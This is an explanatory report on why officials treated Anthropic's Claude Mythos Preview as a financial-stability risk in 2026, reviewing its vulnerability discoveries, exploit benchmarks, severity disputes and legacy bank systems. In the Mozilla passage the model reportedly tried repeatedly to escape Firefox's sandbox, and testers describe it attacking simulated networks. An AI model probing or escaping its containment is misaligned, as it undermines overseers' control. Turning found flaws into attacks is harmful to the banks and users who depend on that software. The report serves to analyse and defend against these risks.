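# Why Claude Mythos's discovery of software flaws was treated as a risk to the financial system

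## What happened in April 2026, and the argument officials made

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose artificial intelligence model with unusually strong coding skills. In testing, Anthropic found that the model could discover serious flaws in widely used software and work out how to attack them, mostly without human help. Anthropic therefore kept it from the public and gave it only to selected organisations. By the end of the month finance ministers, central banks or financial regulators had reacted in the United States, Britain, Canada, the euro area, India, Japan, Singapore and Australia, and some of them spoke of a danger to the financial system as a whole. The link between software flaws and financial stability is not obvious. Some officials gave a worked-out explanation of it, some gave a partial one, and a few gave none in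 public.

### The vocabulary

One of the flaws that Anthropic made public was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security. Some firewalls (machines that filter the traffic entering a network) run on it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), OpenBSD's code had contained a mistake for 27 years that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it, just by connecting to it. Such a mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that someone can use to make software do what its owner forbids. An *exploit* is working code or a method that takes advantage of one or more vulnerabilities, such as a program that makes the connection that crashes an OpenBSD machine.

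The mistake was a *zero-day*, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, for which no remedy exists, until Anthropic told OpenBSD's maintainers about it. They then issued a *patch*, an update that removes the vulnerability. A bank that uses such a firewall but has not installed the patch is still open to the attack, and is in one way worse off than before, because anyone can now read about the flaw. For that bank, the flaw has become an *N-day*, a vulnerability that is public and patched but still usable against machines without the update. Defenders depend on the *time buffer*, the interval between the discovery or disclosure of a vulnerability and its use in attacks.

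Press coverage in April conflated different financial terms. One of these, *operational risk*, is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. It includes hacks, lawsuits and rogue employees, and each firm manages its own. Regulators make banks hold some capital against it, although it is harder to measure than the risk of bad loans or falling markets, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026).

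The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the European Union's financial system as a whole, uses *systematic risk* to mean pressure that hits many institutions independently at the same time. If a hundred banks all have to repair the same database program in one week, each has a problem that did not spread from another bank.

*Systemic risk* is the risk that disruption impairs the financial system's ability to serve the economy. For example, wages might not arrive, firms might be unable to borrow, or depositors might pull their money out of sound banks. A hack can ruin a single bank without causing any of this, but a short failure in a payment system that everybody uses might be enough.

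### From 7 April to the end of the month

Anthropic reported on 7 April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It did not announce a general release. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to the model so that they can find and fix flaws before others find them. Eleven other organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and one bank, JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage. Anthropic said it was hurrying because similar capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and the consequences "for economies, public safety, and national security" could be severe. The announcement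 mentioned banking in a list of examples, alongside medical records, logistics and power grids.

On the same day, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury at short notice. Many were already in Washington for an industry meeting. Bloomberg listed the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs; Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend. News of the meeting came out on 9 April. On 10 April the Bank of Canada's financial sector resiliency group also discussed Mythos, a Bank spokesman confirmed to Karadeglija (2026) of The Canadian Press. The group brings together the central bank, the finance department and the major Canadian banks.

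The spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank opened in Washington the following week. Policymakers had expected to discuss the war in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but Mythos dominated the conversation, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026), a Financial Times report. *Anthropic's Mythos AI sparks UK bank cyber stability alarm* (Bacudo, 2026) reported that Britain's Treasury, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the security agencies met in a resilience forum, and that the European Central Bank began to prepare questions for lenders about their readiness. Singapore's regulator urged banks to close their security gaps on 20 April. India's finance minister met the banks on 23 April, and Japan's did so a day later. Australia's regulator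 wrote to the whole industry on 30 April.

### The reasons officials gave

The American officials who called the first meeting said the least about why they had called it. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News and said that Bessent had gone through the cyber risks with the bankers "to make sure that they were aware of them", according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). That explanation leaves open what the risks were and how far they reached. In a later trade-press account, PYMNTS's *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks*, the officials again advise individual firms, telling banks to take the model seriously and to use it to look for holes in their own defences.

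In the American account, the word "systemic" first came from anonymous sources who described the meeting to Bloomberg. Some of them took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was systemic risk and was unrelated to the Trump administration's separate dispute with Anthropic. A Federal Reserve spokesperson declined to comment. The inference is reasonable, since regulators class every bank on the list as systemically important, but it is based on who attended and doesn't explain how a software flaw would damage the financial system.

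At a Wall Street Journal event on 14 April, Bessent called Mythos "a step function change in abilities" when asked whether China was catching up in AI. Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* includes no comment from him there on why banks were in danger. On 3 May he told Fox News that other AI companies would produce the same jump in power, as Penley (2026) reported. A fuller motive surfaced only in June, in Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*. Payment rails are the networks that carry money between banks, so almost anyone would consider a threat to them systemic. If Semafor is right, the Treasury had a better argument in the spring than the one it made in public.

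Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave a plainer account on 27 April at a roundtable of regulators and industry. In the remarks, which the Fed published on 1 May as *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, Bowman (2026) argued that Mythos speeds up the detection of vulnerabilities, and that a firm can use it to find and fix its own weaknesses while someone malicious can use it to find and exploit them. Later in the remarks, Bowman said that the ties between American and foreign banks pose risks to the global system, but this was in a passage on international rules, and Bowman did not connect it to Mythos.

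Officials elsewhere also warned that a useful tool would be dangerous in bad hands. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, called Anthropic a responsible company but said of Mythos that "if it falls in the wrong hands, it could be really bad", according to The Irish Times on 17 April. She also doubted that any framework existed for governing such models. Tobias Adrian, the IMF's financial counsellor, said on 14 April that AI "can be used for good and for bad" and urged regulators to keep up with the latest threats, according to Bloomberg's *IMF Urges Nations to Stay at Frontier of Mounting AI Risks* (2026). The Monetary Authority of Singapore focused more on speed. Its spokesperson said that advances in AI would "accelerate the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities" and told banks to install patches promptly, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore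 urges banks to fix security gaps amid Mythos AI fears* (2026).

Nirmala Sitharaman, India's finance minister, called the threat unprecedented at the meeting of 23 April. The worry there was that someone might misuse such models to turn software vulnerabilities into weapons. She asked the Indian Banks' Association for a joint mechanism to respond to attacks, and proposed that banks and the national cyber response team share intelligence in real time, according to *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026), from the state broadcaster's News On AIR. She later said in Pune that countering the newer threats would take "something new, something far more versatile", as quoted in Outlook Business' *Sitharaman flags Mythos AI cyber threat*. The phrase "systemic risks" is in the headline of Surabhi's *Mythos threat* (2026) but not in the broadcaster's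 account. Very little in these statements is specific to finance, and most of them would apply to hospitals with a few words changed.

Other officials gave uncertainty itself as the reason for concern. Andrew Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the world's financial regulators. On 14 April, at Columbia University in New York, he said in the month's most repeated line that Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) reports that he urged regulators to understand the implications quickly. The longer quotation in City AM's *Bank of England* shows that he went on to ask how far the new model would be able to identify vulnerabilities in other systems that attackers could then exploit. City AM also took him to mean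 that the threat was as large as the war in Iran, but he named the war and then Mythos as successive challenges without comparing their size.

Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, was blunter on 17 April: "I don't think anybody knows the full implications at this point" (CFJC Today, *Anthropic's Mythos shows need to 'come to grips' with AI risks*, 2026). He still gave two reasons to act: Mythos was not a one-off, and models that can both expose and exploit vulnerabilities make strong defences more valuable. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, compared the model with the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping lane at the centre of that spring's oil shock. Everyone knows where the strait is and how large it is, he told the BBC in an interview republished by MyJoyOnline, whereas Mythos was "an unknown, unknown". This uncertainty was a good reason for officials to meet, but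 it did not show that the damage would be systemic.

Not every financial-stability official listed Mythos as a risk. In a speech on 17 April about where the next crisis might come from, *This time is different?* (2026), Sarah Breeden, Bailey's deputy governor for financial stability at the Bank of England, named private markets, hedge fund borrowing in government bond markets, and stretched asset prices. She mentioned neither Mythos nor cyber attacks. Bacudo wrote that the Bank had begun simulations of how tools like Mythos could affect financial stability. But according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the AI testing that Breeden described was about herding, where many market participants sell at the same moment and deepen a fall in prices.

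### Why finance in particular

In an interview that CBS aired on 12 April, Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, made the boldest claim about the system when she said the world has no way to protect the international monetary system from "massive cyber risks". CBS News' *IMF chief concerned about cybersecurity risks posed by Anthropic's AI model Mythos* reports that she said the risks had been "growing exponentially", and that countries had to cooperate because a problem in one place could easily appear in another. Her reasons, as reported, concern the whole system but don't explain which part would fail or what would fail next.

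Satsuki Katayama, Japan's minister of finance and of financial services, came closest to making an argument. On 22 April she made the familiar point that a highly capable system may reveal vulnerabilities quickly and that malicious actors could exploit them, according to the Financial Services Agency's transcript. By 24 April she had met the governor of the Bank of Japan, the three largest banks and the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and she said much more. The Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026) gives the fullest official reasoning from that month.

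Banks already face enormous numbers of attacks every day, and they cope partly by patching. They might not cope with an attacker who has a wholly different level of capability, and no bank can work out the threat alone. Any large company would face the same problem, but the financial system is highly interconnected and runs in real time, so an attack could quickly turn into "market impacts and a loss of confidence". Katayama said that cyber attacks on manufacturers and logistics firms have been serious but have not shaken confidence in the financial system. Nearly everyone in Japan has a financial account, and those accounts link to public systems, which widens the damage. She also doubted that restricting the technology would work, because future models might be open to everyone, as the free operating system Linux is.

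Katayama therefore concluded that banks must patch vulnerabilities much faster after learning of them. The meeting set up a working group for this purpose, which she described as a Japanese version of Project Glasswing. She acknowledged that although officials assumed an attack would cause prolonged disruption, "we do not yet know exactly where or how that disruption would materialize". She did not mention the age of banks' computers or the software that banks share, both of which are important to the fuller argument.

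The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, touched on shared suppliers in its letter of 30 April. Most of the letter concerns a review of how large firms were using AI, conducted in late 2025, before Mythos was public. APRA (2026) said that Mythos could increase the cyber threat, that AI can shorten the attack cycle, and that firms' patching timetables did not consistently match the faster threat. It also told firms to consider concentration in "common platforms, services, and providers". That phrase is limited evidence of concern about shared suppliers, because the longer passage on concentration is about firms that rely on a single AI vendor. Murdoch reported for Reuters that APRA expected such models to increase the probability, speed and scale of attacks.

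### What journalists and outside experts added

Some of the most specific reasoning in April came from unnamed officials in Washington. According to The Irish Times, they told the Financial Times that Mythos changed the balance between attackers and defenders because it could string several vulnerabilities together on its own, at a scale beyond human capacity. Combining vulnerabilities matters because a flaw that is harmless alone can be one step in a serious break-in.

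The point about old computers came from outside government. Yamazaki's Reuters report on the Tokyo meeting cited "experts" who warned that the model could exploit flaws faster than companies repair them, in sectors such as banking that depend on complex, interconnected and often decades-old technology. Bacudo made the same point and added the one about shared suppliers, that a flaw in one widely used product can affect many institutions at once. Bacudo also wrote that officials were examining whether a wave of intrusions could disrupt payments and undermine confidence in banks, but did not say which officials.

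Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) explained on 15 April that patching is slow even for a willing company, because it needs a complete inventory of its devices and applications and enough trained staff to test each patch before installing it. The law firm expected critical flaws to persist whatever Project Glasswing achieved, because the world has so much software and it is so interdependent. The firm addressed this reasoning to all companies, and its only specific connection to banks was that Bessent and Powell had called in bank chiefs.

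An executive at a large bank in Europe told the Financial Times that the matter was obviously serious if Anthropic's claims were true, but that it was "too early to know". The Irish Times reported that most European regulators had not been able to test the model. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said supervisors had already worked on cyber threats for years. Even the US Treasury's technology team was still seeking access a week after the meeting with the banks, according to The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos and judged it the most capable model it had seen, the AI minister said in remarks reported by City AM. Officials elsewhere were mostly relying on Anthropic's own description. Bloomberg noted that none of Anthropic's published examples came from a financial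 institution. The nearest was a browser attack in which a hostile website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

### The argument in full

No official set out the whole argument in April. Senior IMF officials later described more of it in a blog post that linked shared cloud services to disrupted payments, insolvencies and strained liquidity, according to Computer Weekly. A formal European warning followed in June. The argument has six premises, drawn from the April statements, the experts' additions and those later documents.

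Better tools for finding flaws, slow repairs, fast exploits and capable attackers would together mean more break-ins at more banks, which is operational risk on a larger scale. Because banks share software, the break-ins would happen everywhere at once. Only the claim about payments and confidence implies a danger to the economy, so someone could accept all the other claims, expect a very expensive few years for banks, and still deny that the risk is systemic.

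1. Mythos Preview finds serious vulnerabilities in software that everyone uses, banks included.
2. Banks run many *legacy systems*, meaning old software or hardware still in use that is hard to change, test or replace, and so they repair flaws slowly.
3. Exploits now arrive faster than patches, so the time buffer on which defenders relied is disappearing.
4. Banks share software, suppliers and cloud services. This is a *common exposure*, and it means that one flaw can open many institutions together.
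5. Attackers will obtain the same capability, whether from this model or from a later one.
6. Disruption can spread through payments and through loss of confidence when it hits many institutions at once, or when it hits a *financial market infrastructure*, a shared system for payments, clearing or settlement that other institutions cannot easily replace.

Therefore the risk is systemic, and no bank can remove it by managing its own operational risk well.

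## What Mythos Preview found, and how strong the evidence is

In April, most of the public evidence for the first premise, that Mythos Preview finds serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, came from a technical report that Anthropic published on the day of the announcement. The report, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), describes the search method, explains a handful of flaws in detail and compares the model with its predecessors. It covers both finding flaws and writing exploits for them. A model can be good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, and the evidence for the two abilities is not equally strong.

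### How Anthropic searched

Researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection. They gave Mythos Preview a paragraph of instructions that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program" and left it to work on its own. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and continued until it either reported finding nothing or wrote up a flaw with a demonstration.

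Many copies of the model working on the same program would keep finding the same flaw, so the researchers told each copy to concentrate on a different file. To decide where to start, they had the model score every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defined constants scored 1, and a file that handled raw data from the internet might score 5. At the end, a fresh copy of Mythos Preview judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. Outside security contractors then checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

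Most of the published examples are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not. Operating systems and browsers are prone to these errors, and a standard testing tool can confirm them almost perfectly. This check is useful because language models are known for producing plausible but wrong bug reports. Anthropic had earlier sent 112 reports from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and all of them were genuine. Searching for unknown flaws also rules out the possibility that a model is repeating an answer from its training data.

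### The OpenBSD flaw

The model used this method to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the sender numbers the data so that the receiver can report what has arrived. If the receiver reports that it has items 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the sender needs to resend only 11 to 14. OpenBSD added this feature in 1998. It keeps a list of the gaps and updates it with each new report. The code checked that the end of each reported range was plausible but did not check the start.

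That omission is normally harmless, but the code had a second mistake further on. In one situation it would delete the only gap on its list and then try to attach a new gap to the deleted entry. This could happen only if one number was both too low and too high, which was possible because the numbers have a fixed size and wrap round, as a car's mileage counter does after its last digit. With a starting number extremely far from the real data, both comparisons came out true. OpenBSD then tried to write to a place in memory that did not exist, and the machine crashed.

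This was easy to miss. A programmer who noticed the missing check could reasonably have thought it was harmless, and one who noticed the second mistake could have thought no input would ever reach it. Automated testing with random data was also unlikely to find the flaw. In *OpenBSD 7.9*, an article for the German technology site heise, Plura pointed out that such a test would have had to produce a starting number more than two billion places away from the real gap.

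An attacker could not use the flaw to take over a machine or read its data. OpenBSD (2026) issued the patch on 25 March. Plura notes that the project labelled the three-line patch a reliability fix, and that the crash has probably never happened in practice. A bank whose firewalls kept crashing would still have a serious problem. But the flaw's age, which made the headlines, reflects how well hidden it was and is little indication of how much harm it could do.

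The search that found the flaw took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and also produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the total is the fairer measure of the cost. An organised criminal group could easily afford that total.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

Several of Anthropic's own examples are flaws that Mythos Preview did not turn into working attacks. The model found a 16-year-old error in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues thought the error would be hard to exploit. The model also found a flaw in software that separates cloud customers who share a physical machine. That flaw could let a hostile customer write into the host's memory, but the model failed to build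 a working exploit from it.

In other cases, Mythos Preview turned the flaws it found into working attacks. In FreeBSD, another operating system, it found a 17-year-old flaw in a file-sharing service and wrote an exploit that gave complete control of the server to anyone who could reach it over the internet. This took several hours and no human help after the first request. The exploit worked partly because the protections that normally stop this kind of attack happened not to cover that code.

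Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, held up better. The model found a number of flaws in its kernel, the core of the system, that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them that way, because Linux has several layers of defence. In nearly a dozen cases, however, it combined two, three or four flaws to let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. To use one of these against a bank, an attacker would first need another way into its systems.

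The most quoted number from April came from a test on Firefox. Opus 4.6 had already found a set of crashes in Firefox 147, and Mozilla had since patched the flaws behind them. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could turn these crashes into exploits that ran an attacker's own code. Each model got five attempts at each of 50 crash categories, or 250 attempts in all. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partial control in 29 more attempts.

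Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* listed caveats to this result. Every attempt started from a crash that someone had already found, so the test did not measure skill at finding flaws. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have to get through the sandbox too.

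A stronger objection comes from the system card, the document on testing and safety that Anthropic released with the model. It reports that almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash the model had started from. Anthropic then repeated the test without those two flaws. The table gives the results, which *Firefox 147*, a web summary of the test, took from the system card's charts.

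| Share of attempts | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full exploit, all flaws available | 72.4% | 0.8% |
| At least partial control, all flaws available | 84.0% | 15.2% |
| Full exploit, two best flaws removed | 4.4% | about 0% |
| At least partial control, two best flaws removed | 85.2% | 7.6% |

So the 181 successes exploited the same few flaws in Firefox repeatedly. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws, and Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. The comparison between the models is still valid, since Opus 4.6 had access to the same two easy flaws and mostly failed to exploit them. Attackers also want to find the weakest point and exploit it reliably. But the ninetyfold increase is a poor guide to how well the model would do against an arbitrary flaw.

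Anthropic's other test covered roughly 7,000 places where data can enter about a thousand open-source projects, meaning software whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each got as far as level 3 only once. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten programs, all of them fully patched. The ten "full takeovers" in the April coverage were of these programs in a test, not of organisations.

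*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results in May from two broader tests produced by academic researchers. ExploitBench uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, and keeps V8's own sandbox switched on. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of them, and no other model did so on any under the same set-up. ExploitGym covers 898 patched flaws in many programs, with a two-hour limit and, in its basic version, the defences switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. Anthropic ran the trials of its own models, but it did not choose the flaws alone, and the ExploitBench researchers verified the results. These tests answer the worry about Firefox fairly well, because Mythos Preview's advantage no longer depends on just two flaws.

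An exploit for one program is only part of a break-in. In simulated attacks with many steps, the model did significantly better than its predecessors, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But it could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

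Outside testers whose results appear in the system card reached a similar view. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could attack at least small company networks with weak security, such as those with no active defences and little monitoring. It failed on a simulation of industrial control equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox. The testers regarded these results as a minimum because the model kept improving when it could use more computing power. By 22 May, it had completed both of the AI Security Institute's attack simulations, according to Anthropic.

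### What others found when they used the model

In April outsiders could not verify most of the discoveries, because over 99% had no patch yet and publishing the details would have helped attackers. For some of the withheld documents Anthropic published a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that anyone can later check against the full text. The fingerprint shows that Anthropic had a particular file in April but, as Carlini and colleagues admitted, not that the file contained anything.

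Mozilla soon supplied better evidence. Firefox 150, released in April, included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified, compared with 22 in Firefox 148 that came from work with Opus 4.6. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called it "an extraordinary number". But Mozilla's official notice had only 41 entries, three of which credited Anthropic, and Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* reported suspicions that the rest of the bugs were minor or that attackers could not reach them.

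Mozilla answered this in May, explaining that it groups bugs it finds internally, so three of the entries in the notice together covered 316 bugs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw, not that Mozilla had seen a working attack. Mozilla's engineers assign the rating from the type of crash and assume that someone could exploit the flaw with enough effort. In most cases, an attacker would need to combine several flaws to compromise the browser. The engineers also saw the model try repeatedly to escape the sandbox by a route that human researchers had used before. It failed because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of the browser.

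The suspicion that the flaws were trivial was wrong. A second criticism, that nobody knows how much of the improvement was due to the model, has held up better. flyingpenguin's *Could Mozilla Security Hot Air Fill Mythos Sails?* argued that a proper measurement would compare results with and without Mythos Preview, and that if Mozilla's earlier work was as rigorous as it said, a concentrated effort by other means might have found the same bugs. Mozilla's account partly supports this. Between the 22 fixes and the 271, its engineers built a much better system for directing models at the code and filtering their reports. They credited both that system and the stronger models. With Opus 4.6, the same system had already found what they called an impressive number of unknown flaws. The engineers also found that each better model improved every stage of the work, but they published no separate figure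 for that improvement.

The least impressive result came from curl, a tool for transferring data that is installed more than twenty billion times, in phones, cars and servers. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of curl's roughly 178,000 lines of code, in which Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others were behaviour that the documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg, who leads the project, concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing".

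Curl is an unusually hard target, though. Other AI tools had already prompted between two and three hundred fixes in the previous eight to ten months, which naturally removed the easy flaws. Stenberg made no claim about how Mythos compares on other software, but thought that any project that had never used such tools would probably find a huge number of flaws with Mythos or one of its rivals. Schneier (2026) went further in June, writing in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos is not better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but offered no comparison there to prove it. Still, Carlini and colleagues had described the models already on sale as extremely competent at finding flaws and much weaker at exploiting them. The evidence for a large improvement is therefore good for writing exploits but rather thin for finding flaws.

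By 22 May, the number of flaws that Anthropic and about 50 Glasswing partners had found and rated high or critical had grown to more than ten thousand. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted more than 3.5 times as many high and critical vulnerabilities entering the main public register in June as in the busiest month before the announcement. That count includes flaws found by every method and with every company's models, so it is better evidence for the general alarm about AI than for any claim about Mythos Preview alone.

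### How serious the flaws were

A figure such as "ten thousand high or critical flaws" depends on who rates the flaws. For the April report, human experts reviewed 198 of the model's findings. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues projected from this that the remaining findings would include over a thousand critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. But Anthropic sent the most serious findings to the reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not typical of the rest. Echo, a company that sells software security, raised the same objection to a later and larger sample, Help Net Security reported.

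The May figures were less favorable. Mythos Preview had scanned open-source projects and reported 23,019 candidate flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and high or critical. Nearly a third of the real flaws were therefore less serious than the model had rated them.

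By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) had counted 37,966 candidates from Mythos Preview and the company's other models combined. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a model produces, before anyone has checked it. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 94.2% to be real, though that share includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

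Agreement between Claude and the firms on severity had apparently recovered to 88%, across 1,868 findings. The findings come from a list of flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and the company gives priority to serious ones. Many of the flaws that Claude overrated may therefore have been left out of the comparison, which would explain why agreement looks so much better than in May. Even on this list, the firms confirmed the critical rating for only 170 of the 302 flaws that Claude had rated critical.

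The software's maintainers disagreed with the model more often than the firms did. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Help Net Security looked at 27 flaws with entries in the public register, of which Mythos had rated eight critical. After independent scoring and the maintainers' review, one of the eight was still rated critical.

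One of the downgraded flaws was in Temporal Server, a system for running automated workflows. The model rated it critical because an attacker could interfere with other users' work. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. That requirement depends on how people set up the software and is hard to see in the code. Anthropic similarly explains that maintainers apply their own rules, which the model cannot consult, so one project may rate a flaw critical when another would rate it low. The maintainers gave a reason that others can check in this case, though maintainers may sometimes be tempted to play down flaws in their own work.

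Garrity also found that Anthropic's published totals did not match one another. In November the company lowered three of them, mainly after finding that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates. Even if only half of several thousand flaws deserve a high rating, that is still many dangerous flaws. But a flaw's severity depends on the system around it, so nobody can work out from Anthropic's totals how many ways there are to break into banks. A flaw that is harmless in most places may be serious in a bank with an unusual set-up, and many critical flaws will be unusable behind a bank's other defences.

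### From shared software to banks

Banks run the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else, so much of the evidence applies to them directly. By November the dashboard also listed flaws in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, in nginx, which runs a large share of websites, and in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. A flaw in another encryption library, wolfSSL, allowed an attacker to forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, so a fake bank site could look genuine. wolfSSL's maintainers have patched the flaw.

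None of the published tests covered a core banking system, the software in which a bank keeps its customers' accounts and records their payments. JPMorgan Chase had access to the model from the start, and the ten thousand flaws found by partners may include some in its systems, but Anthropic did not break that total down by industry. The only example from a bank in Anthropic's May update was unrelated to software flaws. The model had helped a partner stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

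There are reasons to expect the model to find flaws in core systems too. It can find logic errors as well as memory errors, and Carlini and colleagues reported several logic errors that let an outsider log in without a password or gain administrator privileges. It can also work on commercial programs whose source code is secret, by reconstructing the code from the compiled program. If Stenberg is right that unscanned code is full of flaws, a bank's private software is a more promising place to look than curl, whose public code hundreds of programmers have improved.

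Anthropic's method needs either a program's source code or a copy of the program, and an outsider usually has neither for software that a bank wrote for itself. Logic errors are also harder to confirm than memory errors because no tool flags them automatically, so the high accuracy rates from April may not apply to them. The bank's own staff would have the code and could run the search, but they would have more false alarms to sort through.

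The first premise is plausible for core banking systems, but no published test has checked it. An attacker may not need a flaw in the core system, however. Employees reach it from ordinary computers, through browsers and servers, and Mythos Preview did find flaws in the kinds of software these machines run.

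## Why old bank computer systems were thought especially exposed

Six days after Anthropic's announcement, Reuters' *Analysis-AI-boosted hacks with Anthropic’s Mythos could have dire consequences for banks* (2026) set out the argument about old bank computers that later coverage repeated. TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, said that banks combine state-of-the-art tools with decades-old software, and that the model could examine the combined systems and find flaws nobody had noticed. Discussions of this risk tend to conflate the claim that Mythos Preview finds old flaws with the claim that banks run old software.

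The OpenBSD flaw was old, but it was in a current product that its developers still maintain and have patched. A bank founded last year could have been running OpenBSD, and would only have had to install the patch. A program from 1985 may contain no more flaws than one from 2025, and long use may even have removed some. But flaws in the older program can be harder to fix, because there may be no supplier to write a patch, nobody who understands the code, and no safe time to install a fix.

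S&P Global (2026) wrote in May that experts saw banks as susceptible because many rely on decades-old systems and the model can detect zero-days. But zero-days also turn up in new software, and the best-known examples from April were all in software that people still maintain. The argument that banks are especially exposed therefore depends more on how slowly they can repair flaws than on how many flaws their old systems contain.

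### One payment through the layers

A large bank's technology has usually built up in layers. The core ledger, at the bottom, is the program that records what each customer has and posts every debit and credit. At many large banks it runs on a mainframe, a central computer designed to process huge numbers of transactions without stopping, and much of its code is in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Connecting software sits above the ledger, passing requests between it and the bank's other systems and converting them between formats. The website and mobile app are on top, and the bank may rewrite those every few years. A bank that has bought other banks often still runs their ledgers too.

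Banks seldom replace the bottom layer of their computer systems. Mitch Siegel, a consultant at EY, said in an interview for Backbase's *The 57-year-old problem hiding in your core* (2026) that the oldest core system he had come across was 57 years old. According to IBM's *Banking on mainframe-led digital transformation for financial services*, many banks are afraid to touch their old mainframe code and make changes in the middle layer instead. Backbase and IBM both sell ways to modernise such systems, so they have a reason to emphasise the problem.

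Suppose a customer uses her phone to pay a £60 electricity bill. The app sends a request to the bank's web servers, which check who she is. Connecting software turns the request into a fixed-length record, the format the ledger program uses, and passes it to the mainframe. The ledger checks her balance, debits the account and returns a confirmation, and more connecting software sends the payment to the national payment system. If her bank acquired her account by buying another bank fifteen years ago, the request also goes through a converter to a second ledger.

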